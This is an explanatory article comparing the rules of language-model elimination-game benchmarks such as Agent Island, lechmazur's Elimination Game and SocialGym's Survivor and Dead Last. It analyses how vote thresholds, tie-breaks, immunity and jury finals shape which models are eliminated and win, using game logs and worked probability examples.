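# How rules and design choices shape outcomes in language-model elimination games

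## What happens in a language-model elimination game, and which rules differ?

A language-model elimination game is a contest in which several large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, talk with one another and vote one player out each round until a winner remains. All the players are models, and each plays for itself. Most designs are based on the American television show *Survivor*, in which contestants vote each other off and the eliminated contestants choose the winner. A program passes messages between the models, collects and counts their votes, and keeps a log.

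Researchers use these games as benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, chose a game because fixed sets of questions have two weaknesses. Models come to answer nearly all of the questions correctly, so the test no longer separates good models from better ones, and the questions leak into training data. Opponents that adapt are harder to memorize. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, value games because the rules determine who won, so nobody needs a second model to grade the conversation.

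But when the rules decide who won, different rules may produce different winners. Designers have made different choices about how to break a tie, how much players may say in private, who picks the winner and what the players are called. A model's score may depend on each of these choices as well as on its skill.

### One round and the final, from a game log

In Agent Island, which Murphy built at Stanford, seven models each play under an anonymized label such as XTFR. Each round opens with private chats. In random order, each player picks another, and the two exchange a fixed number of messages that only they can read. Each player then makes a public pitch to stay in the game, in a new random order. Then everyone votes in secret, naming any player but itself and writing down a reason.

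The player with the most votes is eliminated, even with fewer than half of the votes (a plurality vote). Ties for the most votes require a tie-break, and Agent Island uses a random draw. The program then announces who was eliminated, and all players update their notes on the game. Eliminated players do this too because they vote at the end.

Players can form alliances, which are agreements to spare each other or to vote together. Murphy prints excerpts from one game in which two players did this. In round 1, ZJLW opened a private chat with XTFR and proposed that they protect each other and vote for the same target. XTFR, which had not chosen a target yet, offered a looser agreement that neither would vote for the other that round and both would vote against whoever gave the weakest pitch. ZJLW accepted.

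Two rounds later, five players remained. PXBB and XTFR both warned in their pitches against players who fuss over who is allied with whom. QSZX spoke after them, so it could quote them, and it argued that their similar wording showed coordination. The suspicion had some basis, since XTFR's pitch mentioned understandings with both PXBB and ZJLW not to vote against each other. PXBB, XTFR and ZJLW then eliminated QSZX with three of the five votes. QSZX voted for XTFR, and FDDZ, QSZX's ally since round 1, voted for ZJLW, hoping to break up the group.

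Three votes out of five for the same player are, on their own, weak evidence of coordination. They can be compared with a chance baseline, the result expected if players chose at random among their legal options. Each of the five players had four legal targets, so under random voting a given player would receive at least three votes about 5 percent of the time. Only one player can do so in a round of five votes, so it would happen to some player in about one round in four. The private chats and the written reasons are better evidence in this case.

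Luck may also have decided who left in round 2. QSZX said in its round 3 pitch that it had received three votes in round 2. Six players voted in that round and HQKM was eliminated, so if QSZX's report was correct, HQKM must have received the other three votes and lost the random draw that broke the tie. Players cannot see the ballots, so FDDZ had to guess who had voted for QSZX. It named XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW, although ZJLW said it had voted for HQKM, and this guess influenced FDDZ's own vote.

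XTFR and PXBB both voted against FDDZ in round 4. In round 5 only they and ZJLW remained, and both voted against ZJLW, XTFR's partner from the first chat of the game. If XTFR's two understandings from round 3 still stood, it could not keep both, because only three players were left and players cannot vote against themselves. Some benchmarks report a betrayal rate, the share of occasions on which a player votes against a partner. A vote like XTFR's can raise this rate whatever the player intended.

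A jury final followed, in which eliminated players choose the winner from among the finalists. XTFR told the five jurors that it had applied one standard all game and cited the vote against ZJLW as proof. PXBB stressed that it had told other players directly when it had voted against them. PXBB won. Murphy's excerpts include neither the jurors' ballots nor their reasons, so it is unclear whether the vote against ZJLW hurt XTFR. Murphy notes more generally that aggressive play can carry a player through the early rounds but alienate the players who later pick the winner.

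### The main designs

Lech Mazur (lechmazur on GitHub) released the Elimination Game in 2025. *Elimination Game Benchmark* describes a game for eight models, each labelled P1 to P8 by its seat, or fixed place in the player list. Public talk comes before private talk, the reverse of the order in Agent Island. Each player first speaks once in public, in at most 80 words. Each then ranks the others as chat partners, and the program forms pairs for three private exchanges with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words. A secret plurality vote follows.

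The Elimination Game has by far the most elaborate tie-break. Tied players make short statements and everyone votes again. If the tie remains, the program compares the total votes each tied player has received in the game so far, and it draws at random if those are also equal. Votes from early rounds can therefore get a player eliminated much later. When two players remain, the six eliminated players vote to remove one of them, and the other wins.

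These rules come from a version of the project's page that probably dates from spring 2025, judging by the models on its leaderboard. SourcePulse's *elimination_game*, a later outside summary written about ten months after the project began, also describes eight models, public and private talk, elimination votes and a jury. It does not cover the tie-break or the word limits, so those may have changed.

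SocialGym, a collection of 22 social games by He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, includes two elimination games. Both games have six players, each a different model, and stop eliminating players when three are left. In its version of Survivor, the player with the most votes leaves each round, and a jury picks the winner from three finalists instead of two.

Dead Last, adapted from a published party game, departs further from the television format. Eliminating a player takes more than half of the votes cast. That is four votes when all six players vote and three when five or four do. He and colleagues chose this threshold to force players to build coalitions, and they dropped the original game's penalties for tied targets and for players who vote outside the plurality. Dead Last has no jury, so eliminated players have no say in the final division of points. Each of the three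 survivors proposes a way to divide 100 points, and they receive the points only if all three proposals are identical.

In an earlier paper, *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built a text-based island with a camp, a beach and a jungle, and had GPT-4 play every character. The characters had personal names, written personalities and memories, and they could walk around, fish and search for things as well as talk. In the main experiment, eight characters played, with a vote after every five turns. A random draw broke ties, and a jury of six chose between the two finalists.

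Conversations were one-to-one, but anyone in the same place overheard them. In a sample round with three characters left, Marisol promised an alliance to both Akua and Jamal, then agreed with Jamal to vote Akua out while Akua stood within earshot. Akua and Jamal voted Marisol out, two votes to one. Akua gave Marisol's quiet alliance-building as the reason and did not mention the plot, so the eavesdropping may not have decided the vote. In Agent Island or the Elimination Game, Akua could have learned of the plot only if someone had passed it on.

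GPT-4 played every character in the Pennsylvania games, so they could compare setups of one model but not rank different models. Over 23 games, extra software for setting goals and tracking what others might be thinking made no measurable difference to how long a character lasted. Personality did seem to matter when three characters were "charismatic" and three "aloof". A charismatic character won 82 percent of those 17 games, compared with an expected 50 percent. But when two charismatic characters played four aloof ones, the charismatic side won 7 of 21 games, exactly what chance predicts. The samples are small, partly because a full game cost about $350 to run, but they suggest that the advantage of a trait may depend on the mix of players.

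Thudium and colleagues also noticed characters repeating the television show's slogan, although the instructions never named the show. GPT-4's training data probably included a good deal about *Survivor*, and words such as "tribe" and "immunity idol" were enough to elicit the slogan. Some of what looks like strategy in these games may therefore be recall, and the same applies to any design similar enough to the show for a model to recognize it.

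The table sets the rules side by side. "Not stated" marks a point that the published descriptions leave open.

| Rule | Elimination Game | Agent Island | Survivor (SocialGym) | Dead Last (SocialGym) | Pennsylvania simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8, or 6 in the personality tests |
| Vote rule | Plurality | Plurality | Plurality | Strict majority | Plurality |
| Tie-break | Statements and a new vote, then votes from all rounds, then random draw | Random draw | Not stated | Nobody goes out without a majority; next step not stated | Random draw |
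| Immunity | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated | Hidden idol to search for; effect on votes not stated |
| Final | Jury of 6 chooses between 2 | Jury of 5 chooses between 2 | Jury chooses among 3 | 3 survivors must propose the same split of 100 points | Jury chooses between 2 |
| Private chat | 3 paired exchanges per round, up to 70, 50 and 30 words | Each player starts one per round; number of messages not stated | Not stated | Not stated | One-to-one, but players nearby overhear |
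| Labels | P1 to P8 | Four-letter codes | Display names | Display names | Personal names with personalities |
| Speaking order | Not stated | Redrawn for each phase | Seats shuffled each game; order of talk not stated | Seats shuffled each game; order of talk not stated | Redrawn each turn |
| Scoring | TrueSkill, from finishing places | Plackett–Luce, from the winner only | Bradley–Terry, from pairs of players' scores | Bradley–Terry, from pairs of players' scores | Average finishing place |

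The immunity row has the fewest entries. Immunity protects a player from being voted out in a given round, and on television it is one of the main ways a strong contestant survives. Under Agent Island's published procedure, every remaining player can be eliminated in every round. The descriptions of the Elimination Game and the two SocialGym games mention no protection. Thudium and colleagues let characters hunt for an immunity idol, and the characters talked about it constantly, but the paper does not report whether holding it ever cancelled a vote.

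Other missing rules could directly change a result. In Survivor, for example, three jurors choosing among three finalists can each vote for a different one, and He and colleagues do not say how to break that tie.

TrueSkill, Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry are rating models, statistical methods that turn game results into skill scores. They use different amounts of information from each game. A runner-up in the Elimination Game gets credit for second place, while a runner-up in Agent Island counts the same as the player who left in round 1. The label row matters because a code or seat number reveals less about a player than the model's real name, which should reduce same-provider preference, a model's tendency to favour a player made by the same company.

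### How to tell whether a rule matters

The best evidence is a controlled test, which changes one rule and holds the rest fixed. He et al. tested discussion this way by running Survivor and Dead Last with and without the talking phase, keeping the same models in the same seats. They ran 90 games of Survivor and 150 of Dead Last in each condition. A paired replay repeats a game with the same models in the same seats, with either one rule changed or nothing changed.

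Measuring a rule's effect requires replaying games with nothing changed. When He and colleagues played pairs of Survivor games with discussion and the same seating, the winner differed in 73 percent of the pairs. Models choose their words partly at random, and one different sentence early on can change the rest of the game. A new winner after a designer changes the tie-break in a single game therefore doesn't show that the tie-break mattered, because the winner would probably have changed anyway. A fair test needs many pairs of games and must show that changing the rule alters the results more than replaying does.

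Among the five designs in the table, discussion is the only rule that anyone has varied in this way. lechmazur came close with a version of the Elimination Game that allows only public statements, but published its ratings without saying whether the same line-ups played both versions. The personality experiments at Pennsylvania changed the players but kept the rules the same. Murphy ran 999 games of Agent Island under one set of rules. Nobody in this group has separately tested the effect of the tie-break, the majority threshold, immunity, the jury or the labels.

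Comparing benchmarks is much easier, but it provides much weaker evidence. The Elimination Game and Agent Island differ in nearly every row of the table and in their players. GPT-4.5 Preview is at the top of lechmazur's spring 2025 leaderboard, while Murphy's 49 models go up to GPT-5.5. If betrayal were common in one game and rare in the other, the cause could be the private chats, the number of players, the instructions or the models themselves. Such comparisons are useful for suggesting which rule to test.

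The remaining kind of evidence is derivation from the rules. It establishes what a rule allows or forces without any games, but finding out how often models reach those outcomes requires playing games. One example is the 3–3 tie in round 2 of the Agent Island log, which follows from the rules given QSZX's report of its votes. Another is the effect of jury size. Five jurors choosing between two finalists cannot tie if every ballot is valid, but six can, so the Elimination Game needs a tie-break in its final and Agent Island hardly ever does. If six jurors voted by tossing coins, they would split evenly in 20 of 64 equally likely cases, or about 31 percent of finals. Real jurors have heard the speeches and may hold grudges, so their rate could be well above or below that.

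## How do the vote count and the tie-break decide who goes out?

A benchmark needs rules for how many votes remove a player and what happens when the top players tie. Agent Island, the Elimination Game and SocialGym's Survivor use a plurality vote, so two votes can be enough to remove a player. Dead Last requires a strict majority.

### Plurality and strict majority

The vote rule matters most to small alliances. Suppose six players remain and two of them agree to vote for the same target, while everyone else votes at random. Under a plurality vote with ties broken by a random draw, their target leaves about 75 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent if nobody had coordinated. Two votes are often enough because the other four are usually split among several players. Under a strict majority, the pair needs two more players to pick the same target by chance, which happens about 10 percent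 of the time.

Plurality also makes it useful to split the opposition, because scattered votes lower the number needed to eliminate a player. Under a strict majority, scattered votes only make it harder to remove anyone. In a message that lechmazur quotes from the Elimination Game, DeepSeek R1 told a partner that its vote was fixed on P1 and that P3's vote should go elsewhere.

The majority threshold also better protects players whose allies refuse to vote for them. When six players remain in Dead Last, removing A takes four of the five players who can vote for A, so two loyal allies make A safe. Two are also enough with five players left. With four left, all three other players must vote for A, so one loyal ally can prevent the removal. A plurality vote offers no such guarantee, because the remaining players can still give A the most votes.

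This protection can produce a stalemate. If the last four players form two loyal pairs, nobody can reach three votes, but one more player has to go out before the final of Dead Last. He and colleagues do not say what the program does when a vote produces no majority. The simplest possibility is that the players talk and vote again. If so, the models nearly always break the deadlock, because only nine of the 4,588 games in the SocialGym tournament, which included 150 games of Dead Last, ended at a step limit. If the program instead removes whoever has the most votes, the majority threshold has very little effect.

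Models can rally votes against a player. He et al. used a model to find speeches in Survivor and Dead Last that called for a joint vote against a named player. After such a call, 65 percent of the other players' votes went to that player, compared with the 24 percent expected by chance, and the callers themselves voted for that player 83 percent of the time. Strong models that abandoned their own call usually joined someone else's after theirs had lost support, while weak models voted for players nobody had named. These figures combine the two games, so they don't show whether the majority threshold leads models to coordinate more.

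### How often votes tie

With three players left, each has two legal targets, so there are eight possible vote patterns. Two of them are ties, in which A votes for B, B for C and C for A, or the reverse. With four players, 21 of the 81 patterns are ties. In nine of those ties everyone gets one vote, and in the other twelve two players get two votes each.

Counting the patterns for larger groups in the same way gives the chance baselines below.

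| Players left | Possible vote patterns | Tie for the most votes | Someone has a strict majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 81 | 26% | 15% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 34% | 25% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 42% | 4% |
| 7 | 279,936 | 46% | 6% |
| 8 | 5,764,801 | 48% | 1% |

Agent Island holds five votes, one each with seven, six, five, four and three players left. If everyone voted at random, a game would have 1.7 ties on average, and 88 percent of games would have at least one. The Elimination Game, which starts with eight players, would average 2.2 ties.

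Real games probably have fewer ties, because models talk before voting and converge on targets. When He and colleagues ran Survivor with discussion, 78 percent of ballots named the player who left, compared with 62 percent without discussion. They put the figure for random voting at 55 percent. But if six, then five, then four players each cast one random vote, only about 44 percent of ballots would name the player who left, so Survivor may have a rule the paper does not describe, such as abstentions or re-votes.

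Some players in the Agent Island log treated ties as something to prevent. ZJLW said it had arranged with XTFR to settle on a target after the pitches "to avoid ties", and PXBB and XTFR both presented themselves as players who reduced vote-splitting. There is no sign in the log that they had a particular tie-break in mind, and they may just have wanted to control who left.

Jury votes can also tie, and the tie-break then decides who wins the game. Agent Island has five jurors, so they can tie only when a ballot is invalid. If the program drops one ballot because it cannot read it, the remaining four would split 2–2 in 37.5 percent of cases under random voting, and a random draw would choose the winner. The Elimination Game has six jurors, who can tie even when every ballot is valid, and lechmazur mentions tie-breaks in the final but does not give the steps. If the steps are the same as in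 earlier rounds, the votes each finalist received over the whole game could decide the winner.

In SocialGym's Survivor, three jurors voting at random would produce a three-way tie among the three finalists in 6 of 27 cases, or 22 percent. He et al. say that the jury vote follows the format of the American show. According to CinemaBlend's *Jeff Probst Just Revealed One Of Survivor's Longest Lasting Mysteries*, when two of three finalists tie on the show, the third casts the deciding vote. That rule cannot break a tie in SocialGym's version, because with three valid ballots the only possible tie includes all three finalists and leaves no one to cast the deciding vote.

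### A 3–3 tie under different rules

Six players remain. A, B and C form one bloc, and D, E and F form the other. The first bloc votes to eliminate D, the second votes to eliminate A, and the vote ties 3–3.

In Agent Island the program draws at random between A and D, and everyone else is safe.

In the Elimination Game, A and D make statements and all six players vote again. If the new vote is between A and D only, they vote for each other and the other four players decide. Those four would tie again 37.5 percent of the time if they voted at random, and every time if they formed two equal blocs that never changed their votes. The votes that A and D received in earlier rounds break a second tie. Eight players started, so 15 votes came before this round, and a single vote from round 1 can decide who goes out.

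The American television show *Survivor* handles the same tie differently. We Got This Covered's *What Happens if There Is a Tie in ‘Survivor’?* describes a 3–3 vote among six players. The four players without votes against them vote again between the tied two. If they split 2–2, the group discusses the choice openly. If the four cannot agree unanimously, the tied players become safe and the other four draw rocks from a bag. Whoever draws the odd-coloured rock is out. Surviving Tribal's *how the extra vote actually works survivor 50* confirms that tied players normally sit out the re-vote, because they would only vote for each other.

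If both blocs hold firm throughout, the same six ballots lead to these risks of elimination:

| Tie-break | A | D | B, C, E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Past votes, if A has more | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rock draw | 0% | 0% | 25% each |

*Survivor* once broke ties by counting votes from earlier rounds. Purple Rock Podcast's *The Moment* calls that rule "completely insane", because a forgotten vote from an unimportant player could send someone home much later. The producers dropped the rule after the season set in Africa and had players draw rocks instead.

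A rock draw can put a player at risk who received no votes in the tie. IMDb describes a 3–3 deadlock between Kimmi Kappenberg and Latasha Ajayi with six players left. Both would have been safe from the rocks because they were tied, and three others already had immunity, so only the one remaining player was at risk. Australian *Survivor* makes an exception when four players are left. Chattr's *Did Australian Survivor's Kristin, Morgan and Kate know what 'Rocks' meant?* explains that the players with votes against them then compete at making fire, which puts the risk back on the tied players. A rock draw at that stage would give each of the two untied players a 50 percent chance of leaving.

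The round 2 tie in the Agent Island log followed the same pattern as the worked example, with QSZX and HQKM receiving three votes each. The players' later statements make it possible to reconstruct the ballots. PXBB and XTFR said they had voted for QSZX, and ZJLW and QSZX said they had voted for HQKM. FDDZ said it had kept its promise not to vote for QSZX, so QSZX's third vote must have come from HQKM, and HQKM's third vote must have come from FDDZ.

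The random draw removed HQKM. Under the past-votes rule, HQKM would have had at least one vote from round 1, cast by QSZX. QSZX could have had between zero and two, so we can't tell from the log who would have left. Under the show's rule, if nobody had switched, HQKM and QSZX would have been safe, and PXBB, XTFR, ZJLW and FDDZ would have drawn rocks. PXBB and XTFR later reached the final, which PXBB won, and the rock draw would have had an even chance of eliminating one of them in round 2.

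### How the tie-break could change votes

So far the ballots have stayed the same while the rule changed, but players who know the rule may vote differently because of it. No study of the five designs changed only the tie-break, so the effects below are predicted from the rules, assuming that models look ahead.

Suppose B, A's ally in the worked example, cares only about winning the game. Let M be B's chance of winning if its bloc has the majority among the five remaining players, and m its chance if its bloc is in the minority.

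If B stays loyal and a random draw breaks the tie, B has an even chance of ending up in the majority or the minority, which is worth (M + m)/2. If B deserts, A is certain to go out and B is left in the minority, which is worth m. Staying loyal is better for B whenever being in the majority is better, unless the other bloc rewards B for switching.

With a rock draw, B risks elimination by staying loyal. E or F leaves half the time, which gives B's bloc the majority. C leaves a quarter of the time, which puts B in the minority, and B itself leaves the remaining quarter. Loyalty is worth M/2 + m/4, while deserting during the re-vote is still worth m, so B does better by deserting when m is more than two-thirds of M. For example, if B expects to win 30 percent of games from the majority, it should desert when its chance from the minority is above 20 percent. A welcome from the other bloc would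 make desertion worthwhile at a lower m.

Pajiba's *this weeks dramatic survivor endured an impossible immunity challenge* describes a televised case in which this pressure fell on just two players. Six players were present, but two had lost their votes and two were tied, so the remaining two had to choose openly between the tied pair. If they had failed to agree, they and the two players without votes would have drawn rocks to decide who went out, so each risked a one-in-four chance of elimination by sticking to a preference the other didn't share.

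Breaking ties by counting past votes puts pressure on only one side. If everyone knows that A has more votes from earlier rounds than D, D's bloc can wait, while A's bloc must win somebody over or lose A. A's ally B gains nothing by staying loyal to the end, so it might as well switch and hope for some goodwill.

Under the past-votes rule, votes from the start of the game can also decide a later tie. This favors players who receive few early votes, perhaps by saying little that others could object to. It also makes it worth voting against a strong rival who will probably survive the round, because the vote still counts against that rival in a later tie. If ties are broken by a random draw, the same vote has no effect on later counts. Some models seem to keep track of past votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing with extended reasoning, remarked in the Elimination Game that the votes against it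 had reached four and that some players clearly saw it as a threat. In another message, it told a member of a trio that one of the three would become expendable once Claude was gone, which is an argument for leaving the trio. lechmazur chose these lines because they were entertaining, so they are weak evidence of how often models reason this way.

Game theory can predict the result of an elimination vote more precisely when voters act one at a time. In *Sequential Elimination Voting Games*, Pavloff, Cazenave and Lang (2022) studied voters who take turns removing one or more candidates until one remains. They proved that, for a fixed order of turns, the same candidate wins in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, where each voter makes its best choice at every point given how later voters will respond.

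A voter that looks ahead can sometimes do better by removing its second choice than its least favourite. Suppose two voters each remove one of three candidates, and voter 1 goes first. Voter 1 prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and voter 2 prefers Y to X and X to Z. If voter 1 removes Z, voter 2 removes X and Y wins. If voter 1 removes Y, voter 2 removes Z and X wins. Strategic choices like this can leave the voters as a group worse off than honest ones would, though Pavloff and colleagues found in experiments that the average effect can be much smaller than the worst case.

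The theorem does not carry over directly to language-model elimination games, where players vote at the same time and are themselves the candidates. Suppose six players are left and everyone except A votes for A. No single voter can save A, because if one of the five switches, A still has four votes and anyone else has at most two. Voting for A is therefore consistent with everyone's self-interest, but a 5–1 vote against D would be too. The rules allow several stable outcomes, and the players have to settle on one by talking. This fits the finding that discussion concentrates the votes in Survivor.

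Models may use a tie-break rule badly even when they have been given it. Opper, a website that hosts debates between named models, ran a game in which a tied vote made everyone still playing a winner, so all the players could have won by arranging a tie. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 5 models*, all four recorded votes went to Claude. In the next round, *AI Roundtable Debate · 4 models*, Kimi lost by two votes to one. Perplexity's Sonar Pro cited the tie rule when it switched its vote to Kimi, but it seems to have misread the rule as meaning that eliminating Kimi would leave the other three tied for victory. Two rounds of one game are weak evidence, but they are a reason to doubt that models will respond to a tie-break as the calculation for B predicts.

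A researcher could measure part of the effect without running new games, because Murphy has published the logs of all 999 Agent Island games, each with up to five elimination votes. Counting the ties would show how often the random draw decided who left, and adding up earlier votes would show how often the past-votes rule would have removed someone else. Testing whether the rule changes how models vote would require paired replays in which the players know the rule.

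## How do immunity and a jury final change whom players eliminate?

Immunity protects one player from elimination for a round. A jury final lets eliminated players help choose the winner. Either rule can change whom players eliminate, even if their opinions of one another stay the same.

### What immunity does to a vote

Suppose six players remain and four of them want to remove A, the strongest. If A has immunity, the four need another target. Under random voting, each other player's risk of elimination would rise only from 17 to 20 percent. Players who plan ahead would concentrate the risk, perhaps on the next-strongest player or A's closest ally. Removing the ally makes sense if A's immunity lasts only one round, because A will have fewer friendly votes when it can be targeted again.

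The immune player still votes. When three players remain, the other two can vote only for each other, so the immune player's vote decides who is eliminated and a tie is impossible.

On television, contestants usually win immunity in a contest, and everyone knows before the vote who is safe. A contest protects whoever is good at it, so a benchmark that gave immunity for solving a puzzle would partly measure puzzle-solving.

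Assigning immunity at random gives every player the same chance of protection, but it most helps the players others most want to remove. It also adds luck to the game, which is a drawback when the game is used to rate players. But researchers could measure the effect of immunity directly by comparing the rounds in which a player happened to be safe with those in which it wasn't.

Secret immunity works differently because the other players may waste their votes on someone they cannot remove. The Survivor Wiki, a fan-edited encyclopedia, describes the show's hidden immunity idol, which contestants may find at camp, at a challenge or where they vote. The finder has to decide when to use it and for whom, and everyone else has to plan for the chance that someone has it.

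Suppose seven players remain, and an idol cancels every vote against the player it protects. Five players vote for A, while A and its ally B vote for C. If A uses an idol, C leaves with only two votes. The five can hedge by giving A three votes and B two, but if A then uses an idol, B and C tie with two votes each. With eight players, a majority of six can put three votes on each of A and B, so one of them will leave even if the other uses an idol. A hidden idol therefore makes it harder for a large alliance to control who leaves, even when nobody has found it.

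### Immunity in the language-model games

Of the five designs compared here, only the Pennsylvania simulation is described as having immunity. It had hidden immunity but no immunity contests. One character still suggested that a machete might be useful "in challenges", which Thudium and colleagues count as another sign that GPT-4 recognized the television show.

A separate experiment measured how quickly characters could find an idol in a two-character game with no voting. The idol was in the jungle, the characters needed a machete to get it, and a clue at the cliffs explained how to search. Characters with added goal-setting software found it faster than characters without any additions. Characters with both goal-setting software and software for modelling other players showed no significant advantage. These results cannot show how much protection an idol gives, because nobody could be voted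 out.

Looking for the idol may have hurt players socially in the voting game. Thudium and colleagues followed one character, Akua, who made the idol a goal in round 1 and found it in round 3. Akua reached the final but lost heavily to Alexandra. The researchers attribute the loss to Akua concentrating on the idol and one ally while Alexandra discussed strategy and shared information. The personality experiments are consistent with this, since aloof characters searched and travelled nearly twice as often as charismatic ones and won fewer games when there were equal numbers of each. But the aloof characters also talked much less, so the searching itself may not have hurt them.

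A search can also attract votes. In the sample round with Marisol and Jamal, which comes from a different game, Akua explained a vote against Marisol by also mentioning the search for the idol and calling her a possible "threat in the final round". So the idol could affect a vote without anyone using it. This is only one vote, with a reason given by the voter, and it does not show that Marisol would have survived without an idol to look for.

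### Reasoning back from the jury's vote

To win, a player has to reach the final against someone it can beat, but every player it eliminates on the way gets a vote in that final.

Suppose three players remain and A has immunity, so A can choose its opponent in the final. B is a weak rival and C is a popular ally. Four eliminated players are already on the jury, and whoever A removes will be the fifth juror. Each juror independently votes for A with probability 0.6 against B and 0.4 against C.

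A needs at least three of the five votes. If each juror votes for A with probability p, A's chance of winning is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

This gives 68 percent against B and 32 percent against C. On these numbers A should clearly remove its ally. But if C is angry enough to vote against A for certain, A needs three votes from the other four jurors, and its chance of winning becomes

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴.

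With p = 0.6, that is 48 percent. Betrayal still pays, but the gain over keeping C drops from 37 percentage points to 16.

B might hold a grudge too. If A stays loyal to C and removes B, and B then votes against A, A's chance falls from 32 to 18 percent.

| A's choice | Fifth juror votes like the others | Fifth juror votes against A |
|---|---|---|
| Remove C, face B | 68% | 48% |
| Remove B, face C | 32% | 18% |

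Small changes in how the jury votes can remove the advantage of betraying C. If C has a friend on the jury who also turns against A, A needs all three remaining votes and wins only 22 percent of the time. A's chances also fall if the betrayal puts off the other jurors. If each juror's probability of backing A against B drops from 0.6 to 0.5, A wins 31 percent of the time, slightly less than it would have by keeping C, assuming B bears no grudge.

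Whether other jurors learn of a betrayal depends on the rules. In the Pennsylvania simulation, jurors choose using what they learned about the finalists before they left the game. A juror eliminated in round 1 would not know about a betrayal in round 6, so a late betrayal might lose the betrayer only the victim's vote. In Agent Island, the whole jury hears both final speeches, so the other finalist can tell every juror about the betrayal, or the betrayer can bring it up, as XTFR did.

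The size of the jury also matters. With three jurors, A would beat B 65 percent of the time if C voted like the other jurors, but only 36 percent of the time if C voted against A. If A kept C and faced C in the final instead, A would win 35 percent of the time. One angry juror out of three therefore removes nearly all the advantage of facing an easier opponent. A single grudge matters less in a larger jury, but a larger jury takes more eliminations to fill.

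These figures depend on probabilities chosen for the example. They show which choice the incentives favor and how strong a grudge must be to change the best choice. How often language models hold grudges that strong has to be measured in actual games.

### Why a player might want to lose immunity

A would be better off if someone else removed C. Suppose B has immunity instead. B would rather face A than the popular C, so B votes against C. A and C can vote only against each other, so C has little reason to blame A for its vote. If C then votes for A on the jury out of loyalty, A needs two of the other four jury votes and beats B 82 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when A wins immunity and removes C itself.

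Something similar happened at the end of the first American season of *Survivor*, in 2000. The last three contestants were Richard Hatch, Kelly Wiglesworth and Rudy Boesch. Hatch and Boesch had been allies for most of the game. Hatch deliberately dropped out of the last immunity contest, which was a test of endurance.

Avinash Dixit, Susan Skeath and David Reiley use Hatch's decision to drop out of the contest to illustrate backward reasoning in their textbook *Games of Strategy*. If Hatch had won, he would have had to either take Boesch to the final and probably lose, because the jury liked Boesch, or break the alliance, face Wiglesworth and risk losing Boesch's vote. Dropping out left the contest to Wiglesworth and Boesch. Wiglesworth was much younger and likely to win, and she also had reason to remove Boesch, since he would probably have beaten her in the final.

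Wiglesworth won the contest and removed Boesch. The jury of seven then chose Hatch over her by four votes to three. Boesch was one of the four, so she would have won if he had voted the other way.

Dropping out was still risky. In the five-juror example, suppose A leaves the immunity contest to B and C. A's chance of winning the game is 82 percent if B wins the contest and 32 percent if C wins and loyally keeps A. Dropping out is then better than certain immunity if B has more than a 31 percent chance of beating C. If C would remove A instead, B's chance has to be above 58 percent. Both thresholds depend on B recognizing that C is the more dangerous opponent, because A is eliminated if B wins and keeps C by mistake.

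By the same reasoning, only C benefits from immunity with three players left, provided that everyone ignores old promises and thinks only about the final. If nobody has immunity, A and B both vote C out to avoid facing C in the final. Immunity for A or B doesn't change that. If C has immunity, C can remove A and face the weaker B. Giving immunity to one of the three at random would therefore eliminate A instead of C a third of the time.

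None of the language-model games described here has an immunity contest, so they don't test whether a model would lose one for strategic advantage. If a designer added such a contest, the results would need careful interpretation, because a poor performance might be a good strategic move.

### What model players say about the jury

In several published messages from the Elimination Game, models argue for eliminating players who would be hard to beat in the final jury vote. DeepSeek R1 urged an ally to remove P2 because "P2's jury appeal outweighs ours". Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to break with P8, its closest ally throughout the game, because P8 was too strong to face in the final. In another game, Claude warned that the eliminated players might prefer P7 to itself and suggested targeting P7. Gemini 2.0 Flash appealed to another player's interests, telling P7 that P6 would win the final vote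 and that loyalty was getting in the way.

Some models instead presented themselves as easy to beat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing with extended reasoning, told another player that they would look better in the final beside Claude than beside P5. The jury also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a reason to trade its vote for praise. It offered to vote against P8 if P1 would tell the jury that Gemini had planned an earlier elimination.

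These messages show that models can connect an elimination with the final vote. Because lechmazur picked them for entertainment, they do not show how often that happens or whether it changes who leaves. A model may also cite a rival's jury appeal because the argument is persuasive, while targeting the rival for another reason.

lechmazur also summarizes the reasons that players gave for their votes. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rival's potential to win the final round was one of several reasons for voting against a private chat partner. A summary covers more than a single striking quotation, but this one comes without a count, so the fear of losing the final could have been a common reason or a rare one.

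In the summaries of jury votes, jurors rejected Llama 3.3 70B as self-serving and Mistral Large 2 as too aggressive, and they objected to manipulative tactics by Amazon Nova Pro. They said they preferred finalists who had shown integrity and worked well with others. If those reasons explain the votes, the behaviour that gets a model to the final can make it lose there.

The reasons jurors give may not explain their votes. Finalists in the published excerpts routinely accuse each other of selfishness and broken promises, as DeepSeek R1, Grok 2, MiniMax-Text-01 and o3-mini all did. A juror who calls the loser self-serving may be remembering how it played or repeating what the winner has just said. Jurors may also choose a winner first and then write a respectable reason.

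### What finalists' results can measure

lechmazur's project includes a chart of how often each model wins after reaching the final two. This separates surviving the elimination rounds from winning over the jury, which a model's overall rating combines. Across all finals the average has to be 50 percent, because each one has a winner and a loser.

A model's high win rate in finals is hard to interpret without knowing whom it faced, because the rate reflects both its last speech and the earlier choices that determined its opponent. In the five-juror example, the same player wins 68 percent of finals against B and 32 percent against C. A model good at removing popular rivals will do well in finals even if its speeches are ordinary, while a persuasive model that stays loyal to popular allies may do badly. The chart does not measure how adding a jury changes earlier votes, which would require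 comparing games with and without a jury.

In Agent Island, Murphy estimated how often a juror would vote for a finalist made by a different company than the juror's own, in finals between models from different companies. The estimate was 61 percent for OpenAI finalists, 50 percent for Anthropic finalists, and 41 percent for both Google and xAI finalists. These figures exclude the extra support that finalists got from jurors made by their own company.

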